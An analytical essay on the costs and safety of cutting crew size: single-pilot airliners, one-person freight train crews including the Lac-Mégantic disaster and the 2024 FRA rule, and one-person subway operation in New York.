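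A second pilot did not prevent every mistake. One captain returned to find the first officer with the checklist open on his lap, assumed the first officer had finished the first part, and started further down the list. The crew therefore left the hydraulic pumps on, which could have burned out a motor or started a fire. All 18 flights landed safely at Albuquerque.

Pilots rated their workload from 0 to 100 on NASA's Task Load Index. The pilot flying averaged 53 when alone, and 29 and 35 in the other two groups. The difference was not statistically significant, but with six flights per group the trial could easily have missed a real difference. Pilots also rated safety from 1 (completely acceptable) to 7 (completely unacceptable). Lone pilots gave a median rating of 5, while pilots with a colleague found the flight acceptable. Kramer and colleagues warn that the results may be optimistic,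 because the failure happened so close to the destination that nobody had to choose another airport.

Another of the six failures was harder to diagnose. In *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Drive Shaft Failure*, Kramer, Etherington and colleagues broke the shaft of an electrical generator, which set off many warnings at once. Lone pilots began a checklist as quickly as full crews, after about 100 seconds, but usually chose the wrong one. Three of the six full crews started with the checklist that disconnects the damaged drive, compared with one of six in each of the other groups. One lone pilot was too busy to run any checklist. Cabin pressure fell too low on three of the six lone flights and on two of six in each other group. None of the three affected lone pilots put on an oxygen mask, and neither did two of the four affected crews.

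ALPA's page *Two Pilots on Every Flight Deck are Critical* presents this experiment as proof of an "unacceptable" workload, with pilots shedding tasks and using checklists less. That claim is stronger than the results from these two failures support, although the union's summary covers all the flights. Werfelman (2018), writing for the Flight Safety Foundation, reports that NASA drew a different lesson from the full data, that human pilots are critical to recovering from failures even when they fly alone.

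On uneventful flights, one pilot can usually cope. *Reduced Crew / Single Pilot Operations for Commercial Aircraft* (Johnson) summarizes another NASA trial, in which airline pilots flew alone from gate to gate and made only minor errors, such as missing a radio call. The pilots said they could not have managed in bad weather, at an unfamiliar airport or with any failure. *Single-pilot airline operations* (Harris, 2023) reports a similar result for approaches and landings in an A320 simulator. Flying alone did not significantly raise workload in normal conditions, but workload and errors rose in turbulence and when something went wrong.

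Harris also questions how well the second pilot checks the other's work. Observers on US airline flights counted about 15 errors per flight, mostly in procedures and monitoring, and crews caught and corrected only 18 percent. But 89 percent of the errors had no visible consequence, and crews may catch a larger share of the dangerous ones. Accident records can't be used to measure how well crews catch errors, because they don't include the errors that a colleague caught.

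### What one pilot's pay is worth

Pilots account for almost 7 percent of an airline's operating costs, according to Harris. Estimates of the saving from removing one pilot range from 2 to 4 percent of a flight's cost, and the highest comes from ALPA, which opposes the idea. A design study based on the Boeing 737-300 put the saving at $1.25 million to $4.38 million per aircraft over 25 years. That is about $50,000 to $175,000 a year, and discounting future savings would make it smaller.

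These amounts are well below the pay of the first officers who would leave. A large European low-cost airline employs nine or ten pilots per aircraft, slightly more than half of them captains, which leaves about four and a half first officers. If each cost $100,000 a year, an invented but modest figure, they would cost $450,000 in total. The design study's saving would be between 11 and 39 percent of that. The comparison is rough because the two sets of figures describe different airlines, but it suggests that an airline may save much less than W, the pay cost of the removed post.

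The saving would matter most on small aircraft. Airlines flying 19-seat electric airliners would have to spread the cost of two pilots over few tickets, and removing one pilot's seat and controls would make room for more batteries or passengers. Airlines could also roster crews more easily if they no longer had to pair captains with first officers.

The Aerospace Technology Institute's *Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2019) describes cost as the original motive for single-pilot flight and a possible pilot shortage as another major motive now. In 2021, Boeing expected the world's airlines to need 612,000 new pilots by 2040. A shortage strengthens the social case for single-pilot flight, because a first officer whom one airline no longer needs could soon fly for another.

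### How many flights one ground operator can cover

Every serious proposal moves some of the first officer's work to the ground. Airlines already employ dispatchers, who plan each flight with the captain and then monitor about 20 aircraft at a time. In NASA's concept, ground operators would also read checklists aloud, cross-check settings and, in an emergency, act as first officer for a single flight. If the pilot collapsed, the operator would take command and use the aircraft's automation to land it.

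Suppose a first officer costs the airline w per flight. If a ground operator costs the same and covers n flights at once, each flight pays w/n for the operator, so the pay saving per flight is

w − w/n = w(1 − 1/n).

Before technology costs, the airline saves nothing at n = 1, half of w at n = 2, and 80 percent of w at n = 5. If the technology costs t per flight, the airline breaks even when n = w/(w − t). To save money, each operator must cover more than two flights if the technology costs half as much as the first officer, and more than four if it costs three-quarters as much. If t is as large as w, the airline can't save money at any n.

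*Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), written for EASA, dismisses constant one-to-one support as unrealistic for this reason. Such support would also make talking to the second pilot harder than it is now. Harris cites a proposal for one operator to support five aircraft, perhaps rising to seven, though its author did not say what kind of support the operator would provide.

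The relevant n is the number of flights in the air divided by the number of operators on duty, including those waiting for something to happen. The table gives invented examples for an airline that has 100 flights in the air at its busiest and whose operators can each watch ten normal flights.

| Ground staffing | Effective n | Share of w saved, before technology |
|---|---|---|
| Ten operators watch 100 normal flights | 10 | 90% |
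| Four more stand by for emergencies | 7.1 | 86% |
| Fifteen stand by, in case a storm closes a major airport | 4 | 75% |
| Ten watch and four stand by, but only 60 flights are in the air on average | 4.3 | 77% |
| Each flight needs its own operator for a third of its duration | 2.5 | 60% |

If one flight in 100 needs dedicated help at any moment and emergencies are unrelated, four standby operators are enough more than 99 percent of the time. But a storm affects many flights at once, so the airline needs a larger reserve, which lowers n. Quiet hours also lower n when the airline cannot shrink the shift to match the traffic. Handovers between shifts have a smaller effect. Rutten and colleagues expect an overlap of five to ten minutes, as in air traffic control, and ten minutes is about 2 percent of an eight-hour shift.

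The last row may be the most realistic for short flights, where Harris expects airlines to use single-pilot aircraft. He thinks a ground pilot will probably have to give each aircraft undivided attention during taxiing, take-off, approach and landing. If those phases take half an hour, they make up a third of a 90-minute flight but only a sixteenth of an eight-hour one.

This help could come from a "harbor pilot", who knows one airport well and assists each aircraft as it arrives or leaves, like the pilots who guide ships into port. Researchers have suggested that a harbor pilot could handle four to six consecutive approaches if nothing went wrong. Harris modeled a low-cost airline at a British regional airport with 132 take-offs and landings a day and found that the airline would need at least six harbor pilots on each of three shifts.

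That is 18 shifts of work for 132 movements. Each flight has a take-off and a landing, so it uses about 0.27 of a harbor pilot's shift if the airport at the other end uses its harbor pilots as efficiently. A first officer who flies four flights a day spends 0.25 of a shift on each. At equal pay per shift, the harbor pilots would cost slightly more than the first officers they replaced. Harris does not make this comparison, but he concludes that harbor pilots would probably have to work for the airport and serve every airline. Sharing them would raise n, but the lone pilot would rely on a stranger who might not know that type of aircraft.

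One NASA trial found no meaningful difference between ground operators who had been following a flight before it got into trouble and those who joined with little knowledge of it. This suggests that an airline could keep one shared pool of specialists for emergencies. An earlier trial put the two pilots in separate rooms and found little difference in how well they flew, but each was much more confused about what the other was doing. Video links and shared charts helped.

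Those links would have to be far better than today's. Matessa and colleagues give a delay of 40 seconds for current links. Their target for passenger flights with one pilot is 0.3 seconds, with a failure probability a thousand times lower than today's. They also warn that the existing text-message system does not authenticate messages, so a pilot could accept a counterfeit instruction. Slow or unreliable links increase t, and also reduce n if operators need longer for each exchange. The aircraft must also be able to land itself if the link fails while the pilot is unconscious.

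Before the aircraft moves, two pilots now share up to an hour of preparation, including checking the weather, calculating the fuel and inspecting the outside of the aircraft. An engineer or dispatcher could do parts of this, but the airline would have to pay them, and the captain would still have to sign for the aircraft.

### If the only pilot falls ill

US airlines had 39 cases of a pilot becoming completely incapacitated in flight between 1993 and 1998, or one per 2.2 million flight hours. Such cases rarely end in disaster when there are two pilots. FAA figures for the 1980s include 51 cases on scheduled airline flights, and the other pilot landed safely every time. Charter and similar on-demand flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot.

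Partial incapacitation may be a larger problem. In the EU project's survey, pilots reported noticing it in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, thousands of times the rate of complete collapse. The questionnaire did not define the term, and the answers probably include ordinary exhaustion. But a colleague noticed these cases, and a lone pilot may not notice his own.

Rutten and colleagues want any system that detects incapacitation to react almost instantly, because near the ground a few seconds can be too long. The system would then have to complete or abandon the take-off, choose an airport, fly there and land. Some small aircraft already have an emergency system that a passenger can activate to land the plane automatically. An airliner with a full version of this could fly itself, so the lone pilot would be useful mainly for making decisions that nobody had foreseen. Someone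 who mostly monitors the aircraft would have to make those decisions suddenly, a role that Bainbridge thought people performed badly.

The saving is small enough that even rare failures of the automatic system could cancel it. Suppose that 1,000 short-haul aircraft fly 3,000 hours a year each, and that a lone pilot collapses half as often as someone in a crew of two. The fleet would have about two collapses every three years. It would save $50 million to $175 million a year, or $50,000 to $175,000 per aircraft. If a crash kills 150 people and society values each life at $10 million, the saving pays for one crash every 9 to 30 years. The automatic system would cancel the saving if it failed in more than roughly 5 to 17 percent of collapses, even if flying alone added no other risk.

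Remote control could also prevent some accidents. Harris mentions the Helios Airways crash of 2005, in which a loss of cabin pressure incapacitated both pilots, and the Germanwings crash, in which one pilot deliberately destroyed the aircraft. Someone on the ground with remote control might have intervened in either case. But attackers could also target remote control, and recent jamming and faking of satellite navigation signals show that aviation is vulnerable.

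### Where new captains would come from

First officers learn to be captains by flying with captains. In a single-pilot airline every pilot is a captain, and Harris asks how pilots would gain that experience unless the airline kept some two-pilot flights. Captains also manage the crew, deal with passengers and sort out problems at distant airports, and simulators teach little of that. ALPA's *A Gamble with Safety* (2024) lists better learning among the advantages of having two pilots. Schmid and Stanton note in *The Training of Operators in Single Pilot Operations* (2019) that theoretical discussions have barely touched on training.

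The cost could be considerable. Suppose an airline has 1,000 captains and 1,000 first officers, and each captain serves 20 years. It needs 50 new captains a year. If each must first spend four years flying beside an experienced captain, the airline has to keep 200 first officers and loses a fifth of the pay savings it hoped for. It would also have to run both one-pilot and two-pilot flights, and would lose some of the benefit of easier rostering.

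An airline could avoid this by hiring captains whom other airlines had trained, but that works only until most airlines do it. Each airline would record the full saving in its accounts, while the supply of experienced captains shrank for all of them. Small regional airlines, where many first officers now build up their hours, would be poor training grounds if they adopted single-pilot aircraft first.

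### Manufacturers, unions and passengers

Manufacturers have planned for single-pilot aircraft that the rules don't yet allow. Embraer said it would offer single-pilot capability by 2025, and Airbus suggested its A350 freighter as a candidate. A Boeing executive expected single-pilot cargo flights to come first, with passengers unwilling to board for a "couple of decades". The Aerospace Technology Institute's roadmap projected single-pilot cargo aircraft by the end of the 2020s and passenger aircraft around 2035. These plans date from 2022 or earlier, and large airliners still need two pilots. Rutten and colleagues concluded in 2025 that problems with pilot incapacitation, boredom, cross-checking and ground support were still unresolved.

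Unions object to single-pilot flights for the same reasons they object to reduced-crew cruise. The 1981 task force considered the suspicion that unions were protecting jobs and rejected it, finding that both sides were sincerely concerned about safety. It also noticed that pilots tended to trust the crew size they were used to. A NASA manager has argued that cheaper tickets could create enough new flights to keep the number of pilots steady, which would address the worry about jobs but not the one about safety.

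Insurers and passengers would also have to accept the concept. ALPA cites polls in which the public disapproves, but Harris reports another survey in which half of airline passengers said they would be willing to fly with a single pilot. An airline saves very little when a seat flies empty, so on a flight that roughly covers its costs, losing 2 to 4 percent of ticket revenue would cancel the entire saving from removing the second pilot.

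## Freight trains with one crew member

Freight railroads have already cut their crews to two people, as airlines have in the cockpit, but they have no passengers to win over. An American freight train had about five people on board in the 1960s and two by the 1990s, according to *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), in which a federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, ruled on whether the government may require a second crew member.

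A two-person freight crew consists of a locomotive engineer, who performs nearly every action that moves or stops the train, and a conductor, who leads the crew, manages the train's cars, talks to dispatchers and handles unusual situations such as a mechanical failure. The largest railroads (Class I) still put at least two people on every main-line train. Some regional and short-line railroads (Classes II and III) run trains with an engineer alone, and the practice has been spreading.

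Much of the case for running trains with only an engineer rests on Positive Train Control (PTC), which brakes a train automatically to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by excessive speed, entry into marked-off work zones, and movement through a switch left in the wrong position. A conductor who watches signals and speed limits along with the engineer can catch the same errors, so PTC replaces much of this cross-check. But the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railroad safety, counted eight safety functions of a conductor that PTC does not perform. The table compares some of the conductor's main tasks.

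| Conductor's task | Does PTC do it? | What else could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-check speed, switches and work zones | Largely, while it is working | Nothing on board |
| Notice that the engineer is asleep or ill | No | An alarm in the cab, after a delay |
| Find and fix a fault on a stopped train | No | The engineer, on foot, or someone sent by road |
| Set hand brakes on a standing train | No | The engineer, on foot, or someone sent by road |
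| Uncouple cars to open a blocked crossing | No | Someone sent by road |
| Tell firefighters what the cars contain | No | A dispatcher with accurate records |

The cab alarm, called an alerter, sounds when the engineer has not touched the controls for some time and stops the train if nobody responds. *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (Federal Railroad Administration, 2024) gives the interval as 110 to 130 seconds for locomotives moving below 20 miles per hour. At 19 miles per hour, a train covers about 0.6 miles in that time. A conductor might notice sooner that the engineer was unresponsive, or keep the engineer awake by talking. Losing the only person at the controls is a smaller problem on a train than on an airliner because a train can stop, but an engineer who had fallen ill would be alone in the cab until someone reached the train.

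Some of the conductor's work is hard to list. A former engineer told the FRA about a small child on the track who did not react to the horn or bell. The conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive and waved the child away. Other witnesses described a conductor who uncoupled a stopped train to let an ambulance through. PTC sometimes has outages or fails to start, and a lone engineer then has no cross-check.

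### What happened at Lac-Mégantic

The American argument over one-person train crews started with an accident in Canada. At about 10:50 p.m. on July 5, 2013, a Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway train carrying 7.7 million liters of crude oil in 72 tank cars arrived at Nantes, Quebec, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*. The engineer, its only crew member, parked it on a slope on the main track and left it for the night.

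The engineer set the hand brakes on all five locomotives and two cars and shut down every locomotive except the first. Railway rules required that the hand brakes hold the train by themselves and that the engineer test this. According to JOIFF's *Incident Report* (2014), a notice for industrial emergency services, he left the locomotives' air brakes on during his test, which gave the false impression that the seven hand brakes were enough.

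After the engineer left, the running locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut down its engine, following railroad policy, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Report Lists Many Contributing Factors in Lac-Megantic Derailment* (2014). With every engine off, nothing supplied air to the brakes. The Sun Journal, quoting the Board's report, says that air leaked out of the system until the train depended on the hand brakes alone, which could not hold it.

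The train began to roll just before 1 a.m. It traveled about 7.2 miles and reached 65 miles per hour before 63 tank cars derailed near the center of Lac-Mégantic, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Rail transportation safety investigation R13D0054* (2014). About 6 million liters of oil spilled. The explosions and fire killed 47 people and forced 2,000 from their homes.

The Board identified 18 contributing factors. Its chair, Wendy Tadros, said the causes went "far beyond the actions of any single person" (UPI, 2014). Railway Age's *TSB cites lax Transport Canada oversight in Lac-Mégantic disaster* lists poor locomotive maintenance and inadequate securing of the train among the immediate causes.

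According to the FRA's summary, which the dissenting judge in the Eleventh Circuit case quotes, the Board could not conclude that the one-person crew had contributed to the accident. The Board did not establish whether a second person would have prevented the runaway.

A second crew member might have set more hand brakes, or noticed that the air brakes were still on during the test. But a colleague with the same habits might also have accepted the test. And because the train stood unattended overnight, the second crew member would probably have been gone by the time the fire started.

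The FRA, the American rail regulator, cited the disaster in 2016 in support of a two-person rule, but in 2019 it blamed the accident on a crew member breaking the rules, not on his lack of a colleague. That reasoning is weak because cross-checks exist in large part to catch broken rules.

The FRA also changed its interpretation of a collision at Casselton, North Dakota, where a crude-oil train hit a derailed grain train. One train had two people aboard and the other had three, so a second person had not prevented the accident. But crew members helped keep the oil fire under control, which the FRA first took as evidence for larger crews. In 2019 it decided that one person with a good emergency plan could have done the same.

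### A rule withdrawn and a rule upheld

In March 2016 the FRA proposed to require at least two crew members on most trains, but admitted it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were more or less safe. In May 2019 it withdrew the proposal, citing the same lack of evidence. Its administrator, Ron Batory, relied partly on a study by the consulting firm Oliver Wyman, which found no concrete evidence that two-person crews were safer. The Association of American Railroads had commissioned the study, according to FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA’s two-person rail crew rule*.

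In the withdrawal, the FRA also declared that states could no longer set their own minimum crew sizes. California, Washington and Nevada sued, and in 2021 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit threw out the withdrawal. FreightWaves' *US Circuit Court rejects FRA’s actions on train crew size* reports that the judges found the FRA had in effect approved one-person crews nationwide without giving the public a chance to comment. They also held that missing data could not justify overriding state safety laws. They did not say that a two-person rule was necessary.

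The FRA started again in 2022 and issued its final rule in April 2024. Two people are the default, and the second must travel with the train. The exceptions depend on the railroad and the cargo:

- A regional or short-line railroad that had run one-person trains for at least two years may continue, even with hazardous cargo if it already carried it that way. It must notify the FRA, adopt rules on communication and accident response, and install alerters.
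- A regional or short-line railroad may start new one-person trains on the same terms if they carry none of the most hazardous materials.
- Class I railroads, and any railroad that wants to start carrying hazardous materials with one person, need the FRA's special approval.

To get approval, a railroad must submit a risk assessment that identifies the hazards of using one person, calculates the risk of each and explains how the railroad will reduce it. The public has 60 days to comment. The FRA approves the plan only if the agency judges it "as safe or safer" than a two-person crew. The railroad must then report its safety data every year.

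Six railroads and two trade associations challenged the rule, and on August 11, 2026 the Eleventh Circuit upheld it by two votes to one. Judge Robin Rosenbaum wrote for the majority that an agency may act without "gold-standard quantitative data" and may try to prevent accidents before they happen. The majority accepted the FRA's four reasons for caution: trains were getting longer and accidents caused by human error were rising; research had described how much engineers and conductors rely on each other; PTC was new and sometimes failed; and railroad workers and others had described accidents that a second person had prevented. The railroads had produced no evidence that crew size did not matter.

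Judge Elizabeth Branch dissented, arguing that the FRA had found largely the same evidence inadequate in 2019 and had not explained why it was now sufficient. The study behind the claim about longer trains used data from 2008 to 2017, and a source for the concern about new technology dated from 2009. The FRA had also not shown that the accidents blamed on human error were related to crew size.

The majority and the dissent disagreed mainly about what to do without proof that one-person crews are less safe. The majority allowed the FRA to put the burden of proof on the railroads, while the dissent would have let the railroads choose their crew size until the FRA had a better explanation.

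After the ruling, the railroad associations said they were considering their options. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1*, written by an opponent of the rule, predicts a request for review by the full Eleventh Circuit, then an appeal to the Supreme Court. The Trump administration had defended the rule, and the engineers' union BLET thanked it. The union now wants Congress to pass a law requiring a certified engineer and a certified conductor, because a later administration could rewrite the regulation.

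Congress has moved toward requiring two-person crews but has not enacted the requirement. On May 21, 2026, a House committee voted 54 to 11 to add the Railway Safety Act, which includes a two-person mandate, to a large transportation bill (Bloomberg Law, *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel*, 2026). The committee then approved the whole bill 62 to 2 (Holland & Knight, 2026). In July, Shelley Moore Capito, the chair of a key Senate committee, leaned against attaching the rail measure to a short-term extension of the current law (Ogozalek and Marquette, *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language*, 2026). Congress passed a short-term extension, which President Trump signed on September 2. Jeans-Gail (*Capitol Hill Passenger Rail News Roundup*, 2026) describes it as a way to gain time to negotiate the long-term bill.

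### The missing pay in the cost estimate

The FRA estimated that the 2024 rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years. The estimate covers alerters, new operating rules, notices, risk assessments, annual reports and the government's own work. The FRA put no dollar value on the benefits because it lacked the data.

The FRA also counted no cost for conductors' pay. It reasoned that railroads already using two people would have no new cost, and that those wanting to use one could apply to do so. Branch considered this absurd. The FRA had said at the court hearing that it expected two people to remain the norm, so some railroads would keep paying conductors they would otherwise have removed.

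The majority replied that the railroads were speculating about how many applications the FRA would refuse. It also pointed out that pay had never been a large part of the FRA's figures. The high cost estimate for the 2016 proposal was $27.7 million over ten years, but only $2 million of this was for additional crew members, down from $8.7 million before exceptions.

All of these amounts are much smaller than what railroads could save by removing conductors on a large scale. At the 7 percent annual discount rate the FRA used, $6.6 million over ten years is equivalent to about $940,000 a year. If a conductor costs a railroad $130,000 a year, an invented figure, $940,000 would pay for about seven conductors. Removing 1,000 conductors would save $130 million a year, about 140 times as much.

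The railroads called these lost savings the rule's largest cost, but they gave the court no usable estimate. Union Pacific and the Association of American Railroads repeated figures calculated for the 2016 proposal. Union Pacific's figures assumed a permanent ban on one-person crews for certain hazardous trains, which the 2024 rule does not contain. Railroads and other businesses claim the whole Railway Safety Act would cost billions, according to FreightWaves' *AAR slams “hypocrisy” as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included*, but the act covers much more than crews.

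Collective bargaining, like the rule, helps keep conductors on trains. In 2019 the FRA noted that railroads and unions had settled staffing questions under the Railway Labor Act since 1926. Without a federal rule, a Class I railroad would still have to bargain over staffing and might have to pass part of the saving on to the remaining engineers as higher pay. This would increase B, the cost of the burden on whoever remains, in the net-saving formula.

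For society, $130 million a year would be a large saving. If each death counts as $10 million, and property damage and other costs are ignored, cancelling that saving would take an additional disaster as deadly as Lac-Mégantic every three and a half years. The railroads add that trucking companies may automate and undercut them if trains must carry two people. If freight then moved to the roads and trucks had more accidents carrying it, requiring a second crew member could make transport as a whole less safe, depending on how much freight moved.

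### What accident records can and cannot settle

The FRA's main statistic is the rate of train accidents caused by human error, which rose from 0.95 per million train miles in 2013 to 1.34 in 2022. But Class I railroads, which run most of the country's train miles, had at least two people on their main-line trains throughout that period, so the rise is little evidence of what happens when one of them is removed. It may mean that work on trains has become harder and a second person is more valuable, or that a second person does little to prevent these errors.

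Comparing one-person trains with the rest would also be misleading. One-person trains run mainly on smaller railroads, whose operations the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) describes as generally less complex. If one-person trains have few accidents, that may be because they are shorter and slower. The accident records are incomplete as well. In 2016 the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that the FRA's accident form state how many people were in the controlling cab, because the form gave only the number of people on the whole train.

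Investigators could answer part of the question with better records. Suppose two-person trains have 1.34 human-error accidents per million miles, and one-person trains in similar conditions have twice that rate. Investigators would need about 7 million miles of one-person operation to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the one-person rate were only a quarter higher, they would need about 83 million miles.

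A short line that runs 150,000 train miles a year would take 45 years to reach the smaller number, but 100 such railroads together would reach it in less than six months and the larger number in five and a half years. The FRA could therefore study ordinary accidents if it pooled the railroads' results, recorded the miles and compared similar trains. Disasters like Lac-Mégantic are too rare to study this way, and ordinary accidents may be a poor guide to them.

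There is no mileage data for long Class I trains with one crew member. The railroads called the FRA's approval standard "virtually impossible to satisfy in practice", and the majority rejected that claim as unsupported. But the railroads do face a real difficulty, because they need evidence to win approval and can gather the most direct evidence only after they get permission. They could collect some evidence with both people on board by logging every time a conductor catches an error that PTC and the engineer have both missed, and how often and how long the conductor works on the ground.

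### Why European trains are an imperfect comparison

In their dispute with the FRA, the largest railroads also pointed to trains in other countries. Freight trains in much of Europe routinely run with a single driver. But the main European freight corridors are built for trains up to 740 meters long, a little under half a mile, while some American trains are nearly 3 miles long.

Train length matters because much of the conductor's remaining work involves walking. At 2 miles per hour on loose stone, walking to the last car takes 14 minutes on a 740-meter train and an hour and a half on a 3-mile train. A lone European driver can deal with a fault at the rear and be back in the cab within an hour, while a lone American engineer might be away from the controls for more than three hours, with the train blocking the line and perhaps several road crossings.

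European main lines also have denser signaling, which gives the driver more frequent information about the track ahead and helps controllers keep other trains away from a stopped one. PTC has narrowed this gap by enforcing limits that an American engineer might miss. But the gap in walking distance has widened as American trains have grown longer. The European example is therefore more relevant to a short American train on a PTC line than to the long trains on which Class I railroads could save the most.

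### Moving the conductor into a truck

Class I railroads have proposed alternatives to the on-board conductor, including "ground-based conductors" and "expeditors". A conductor with a truck would cover a stretch of railroad and drive to any train that needed help. This changes the support staff more than it removes it. The railroad would save W, the conductor's pay on each train, but would pay S for the conductors on the road.

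A conductor in a truck could reach some faults sooner than one on the train. An on-board conductor needs 90 minutes to walk to the end of a 3-mile train, and in that time a truck averaging 40 miles per hour covers 60 miles. Regular shifts near home might also make the job less tiring than traveling with the train. But the on-board conductor is already close to faults at the front of the train, and some track is far from any road.

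The saving depends on how many trains each conductor covers, as with the airlines' ground operators. Suppose ten trains are on a territory at any time, each needs help once every 50 hours, and each job takes an hour and 45 minutes including the drive. One conductor would be busy 35 percent of the time. The railroad would save 90 percent of the on-board conductors' pay, before the cost of the truck, but about one call in three would come while the conductor was out on another job. With two conductors, only about one call in twenty would have to wait, and the saving would fall to 80 percent.

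Even two conductors would leave a large saving in this invented example, so the proposal is more plausible than its aviation equivalent. Storms and extreme cold would make the proposal work less well, because they stop many trains at once. On a single-track line, each stopped train also delays the ones behind it. The railroad and its customers would bear the cost of these delays, and drivers waiting at blocked crossings would lose time that the railroad's accounts don't include.

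A road-based conductor also cannot do jobs that require being in the cab, such as keeping a tired engineer alert or noticing a child on the track. Under the 2024 rule, a train with such a conductor would count as a one-person train, so a Class I railroad would need special approval to run it. The rule also requires smaller railroads with one-person trains to plan how to clear a crossing when emergency responders ask, and help that is an hour away by road may arrive too late.

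## Subways and passenger trains without a conductor or guard

Nearly every New York subway train carries an operator, who drives, and a conductor, who rides near the middle, opens and closes the doors and helps passengers. On most other subways, the driver took over the conductor's work long ago. In Britain, the conductor is called a guard, and there is still debate about whether trains need one.

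One person can run a subway train more easily than a long freight train. A subway train is at most about 600 feet long, runs on closed track and is usually a minute or two from the next station. If the driver collapses, a safety device stops the train, and help is nearby.

### What the driver takes over

At every stop, someone has to open the doors on the correct side, decide when to close them, and make sure nobody is caught in them before the train leaves. A conductor in the middle of a 183-meter New York train looks along about 90 meters of platform in each direction, while a driver working alone has to check all 183 meters from the front.

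On a straight platform, the driver can look out of the window or use a mirror to check the doors. Where the platform curves, cameras send pictures to screens in the cab or at the end of the platform. An interlock circuit keeps the train from pulling away until the doors have closed, but it may not detect something as thin as a strap or a finger. On lines with automatic train control, a computer drives between stations, so the driver has little to do except work the doors and watch. Some lines have a second set of doors along the platform edge to keep people off the track.

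Checking the doors fits the driver's job well because the train is standing still at the time, whereas a captain flying an approach alone would have no such pause. On a two-person train, the conductor normally checks the doors and the driver relies on the result, so there is still one check after the driver takes over. But a lone driver has to look ahead as the train pulls out and can't keep watching the platform as a conductor can.

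The driver's check may also take longer. Suppose it adds three seconds at each of 30 stops on an hour-long trip. The line then needs 2.5 percent more train and driver time to provide the same service, which is small compared with the savings from halving the crew's pay. The delay matters more at rush hour. If trains run every 120 seconds and the busiest station limits how often they can depart, three extra seconds there reduce the line's capacity from 30 trains an hour to about 29.

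### How common one-person trains are

In *How Many People Does It Take to Operate a Train?* (2025), researchers at New York University's Marron Institute looked at more than 400 subway and commuter rail lines in 36 cities across countries including Canada, Spain, Korea and Turkey. They found that fewer than 6.25 percent still used two-person crews, while the rest had one person operating the train or none.

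The survey shows how common the practice is, but it did not compare accidents or costs. The researchers chose the cities, so the percentage may not hold for every railway. It also gives a quiet branch line the same weight as a crowded trunk line. Accounts differ on the number of lines surveyed. Reinvent Albany, which opposes mandatory conductors, describes the same survey in *94% of World’s Subways Operated by One Person* (2025) as covering the world's 270 biggest lines.

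The researchers also took part in a political dispute over a state law requiring conductors. NYU Marron Institute's *Research on Subway Operators Influences New York Governor* describes the survey as a "credible counternarrative" to the case for the law, and the program's director later signed a letter opposing a second version of it.

Still, the long history of one-person train operation counts in its favor. According to Reinvent Albany's *Please veto A4873/S4091, prohibiting MTA use of one-person train operation* (2025), a letter from four civic and business groups, Paris adopted it in 1968, Stockholm in 1975, Philadelphia in 1984, Chicago in 1998, London in 2000 and Boston in 2012. If accidents or extra staff had regularly cancelled out the savings, some of these cities would probably have brought conductors back.

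In a 2022 report quoted in Streetsblog NYC's *The Price Is Wrong* (2022), New York's transit agency, the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), said that riders and elected officials wanted to keep both crew members because New York's trains are much longer than most. Pedestrian Observations' *New York Isn’t Special* (2025), a blog post by one of the survey's authors, counters that New York's trains are 151 or 183 meters long on most lines, while some in Tokyo are about 200 meters long and those on one of the RER lines that cross Paris are 220 meters. It adds that London's trains are more crowded at their peak and that one old Paris line has curves about as tight as New York's. These comparisons show that length, crowds and curves don't rule out one-person trains, though New York would still have to equip its own platforms.

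### Why the New York estimates differ

Published estimates of what New York would save range from $221 million to $500 million a year. All of them come from the Citizens Budget Commission, a fiscal watchdog group.

| Estimate | What would change | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Half of the conductors' posts go by 2024 | $221 million |
| 2025 | All of the conductors' posts go | $442 million |
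| 2026 | Every line has one person per train | $500 million |
| 2026 | Only the L and 7 lines change | $36.5 million |

The estimated saving appears to double between 2021 and 2025 because the earlier figure counts only half of the conductor posts, not because pay rose. Armlovich (2021), in *The Track to Fiscal Stability*, projected that the MTA would spend $442 million on subway conductors in 2024, but assumed it could remove only half of their posts by then because other American cities had converted gradually. The 2025 letter to the governor cites the same report but uses the full amount. NYU Marron Institute's *Transit Costs Project Questions Two-Person Crews on NYC Subways* quotes the commission's president on a saving of over $440 million as conductors retire or change jobs, so the larger figure is the saving once all the posts are gone.

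Armlovich's $221 million works out to about $140,000 for each of 1,582 posts. That is far above the $85,000 starting pay that Pedestrian Observations gives for New York's transit workers, so it presumably includes benefits and the higher pay of experienced staff. The number of posts may be slightly too high because it counts everyone who worked as a conductor at any time in 2019, including people who retired that year.

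Retirements could allow the change without layoffs. Of the 8,047 operators and conductors on the 2019 payroll, 2,157 would have served at least 25 years by the end of 2024. If they retired and conductors moved into the vacant operators' jobs, those retirements alone could cover the 1,582 posts. Relying on retirements would delay the saving, however. If the MTA removed a tenth of all conductors' posts each year, it would save about $2.4 billion over the first ten years, a little more than half of what an immediate change would save.

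These figures cover only W, before the costs of removing the posts. Armlovich expected training, cameras and mirrors to cost little, based on Chicago's experience. Before converting, Chicago's transit agency expected to save $13.8 million a year after costs, about 9 percent of its spending on running trains. The cost of running a train for an hour then fell by 23 percent between 1997 and 1998. Other changes may have contributed, but the fall is consistent with a saving that remained after costs.

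Including New York's new signals in the calculation makes a much larger difference. Reinvent Albany's *Memo of Opposition* (2026) puts modern signals at $10.4 billion of the MTA's capital programs for 2020 to 2029 and warns that a conductor requirement could waste this money. If the signals' only purpose were to let trains run without conductors, paying for them would take more than 23 years of savings at $442 million a year. But new signals also let trains run closer together and replace worn-out equipment, and Stockholm converted in 1975 without signals of this kind. The changeover itself therefore mainly requires paying for cameras, mirrors, training and whatever the union can negotiate.

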